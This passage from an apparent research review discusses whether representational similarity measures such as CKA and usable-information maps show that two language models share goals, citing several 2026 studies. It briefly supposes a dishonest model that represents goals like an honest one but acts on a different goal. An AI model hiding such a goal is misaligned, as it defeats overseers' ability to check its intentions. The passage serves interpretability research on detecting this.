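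The two bird students classify equally well, but a linear probe can recover almost none of the attributes from the first student, and guessing would score 0.03. Part of the gap may come from how well training succeeded, because on the synthetic and bird data, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than those trained to minimise it. The theorems cover only the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested them on language models.

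### Similarity as recoverable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity, but not the reverse.

Under one definition, two representations are similar if each contains everything the other contains about the input. If a map s turns the first network's activations h into the second's, then feeding s(h) into the rest of the second network gives exactly the second network's outputs. When such maps exist in both directions, any task that one representation supports, the other supports too. In practice, the comparison restricts how this information may be extracted, for example to linear maps, and measures the share of the variance in each representation that such a map can predict from the other. The lower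 of the two shares is the measure of similarity.

This definition doesn't depend on angles or distances unless the allowed maps are restricted to rotations. With linear maps, networks 1 and 2 in the earlier table are perfectly similar, although their hidden distances differ by factors of 3. Networks 1 and 3 are also perfectly similar, because functional similarity concerns what an ideal final stage could compute from the activations, not what each network's own final stage does with them. Network 3's activations contain all the information needed to produce network 1's outputs, but network 3 produces the opposite outputs. So the theorem doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues, and it doesn't imply that two models with the same information have the same goal.

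The experiments support the theorem within these terms. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, pairs whose representations could be predicted almost perfectly from each other nearly always supported the same classification accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity also supported the same accuracy. Almudévar and Ortega compared only networks of the same general type, and none was a transformer.

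### Measurements on language models

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared pairs of models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.951 on problems where the two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they agreed. If similar representations led to similar decisions, CKA should be higher where the models agree. The two groups contain different problems, and CKA can rise when a group is small relative to the number of dimensions, so the gap is not strong evidence that models disagree more when their representations are more similar. But the result makes it unlikely that a high CKA indicates agreement.

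Usama and Chang also found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, so much of the similarity must come from the architecture. The models were less alike in later layers. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that.

Some evidence does link similarity in activations to how models behave together. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models play games in 276 pairs, including pairs of copies of the same model. Pairs with more similar activations, as measured by CKA, cooperated better, even after controlling for model size and differences in ability. In a game where one model guesses a secret word from the other's hint, correct guesses rose by about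 66 percent from the least to the most similar pair. More similar pairs also wrote stories that were less original.

So CKA does predict how well two models work together. But two selfish models could be very similar inside and still do badly in a game that rewards generosity. The link was strongest in the early layers, and Potter and colleagues suggest that shared word meanings may explain it. Shared word meanings would help models guess words whatever their goals were.

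An overall score can also hide a weaker match among small distances. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared the distances between sentences in 16 models. The rank correlation between two models' distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among close neighbours. Some drop is expected, because distances between close neighbours vary less. But if the same pattern holds for goals, two models may both place honesty far from making money and still differ in which of two kinds of honesty they place closer to a third.

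In the same study, the correlation was 0.52 within groups of prompts that set the same task in different words. The task didn't vary within a group, so the correlation must have come from something else, such as phrasing. A similar correlation between two models' distances for 20 goals could come from the wording of the goals.

### Comparing the goals of two models

If the distances between goals in two models are highly correlated, an experimenter who finds a relation between distance and behaviour in one model has reason to expect the same relation in the other, but would still have to measure the second model's behaviour.

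An identical arrangement of the 20 goals in two models would not be evidence that the models pursue the same goal. A model needs some representation of deception to recognise a scam or write a convincing villain. An honest model and a dishonest one could therefore arrange the goals identically and differ only in which goal determines their actions, much as networks 1 and 3 differ only in how they use their hidden vectors.

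Comparing a single goal vector across two models requires a map between their activations. An experimenter could fit this map on ordinary text, using many more samples than the activations have dimensions, and then apply it to the first model's goal vector. Limiting the map to rotation and overall scaling preserves the angles between the first model's vectors. The cosine between the mapped vector and the second model's own goal vector is easier to trust if the mapped vector also steers the second model the way the original steered the first.

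The most useful baseline for comparing two training runs is a third run that repeats one of them with a different random seed, because even runs on the same data will not give identical goal vectors after mapping. The experimenter should also compare behaviour between the repeated runs, since models trained on the same data can behave differently.

If the models share a vocabulary, the experimenter can compare their logits directly. This reveals differences in rare actions, which can exist even when the KL divergence is small. Most of a language model's unlikely tokens are unrelated to its goals, so it makes sense to look first at the tokens that stand for actions.
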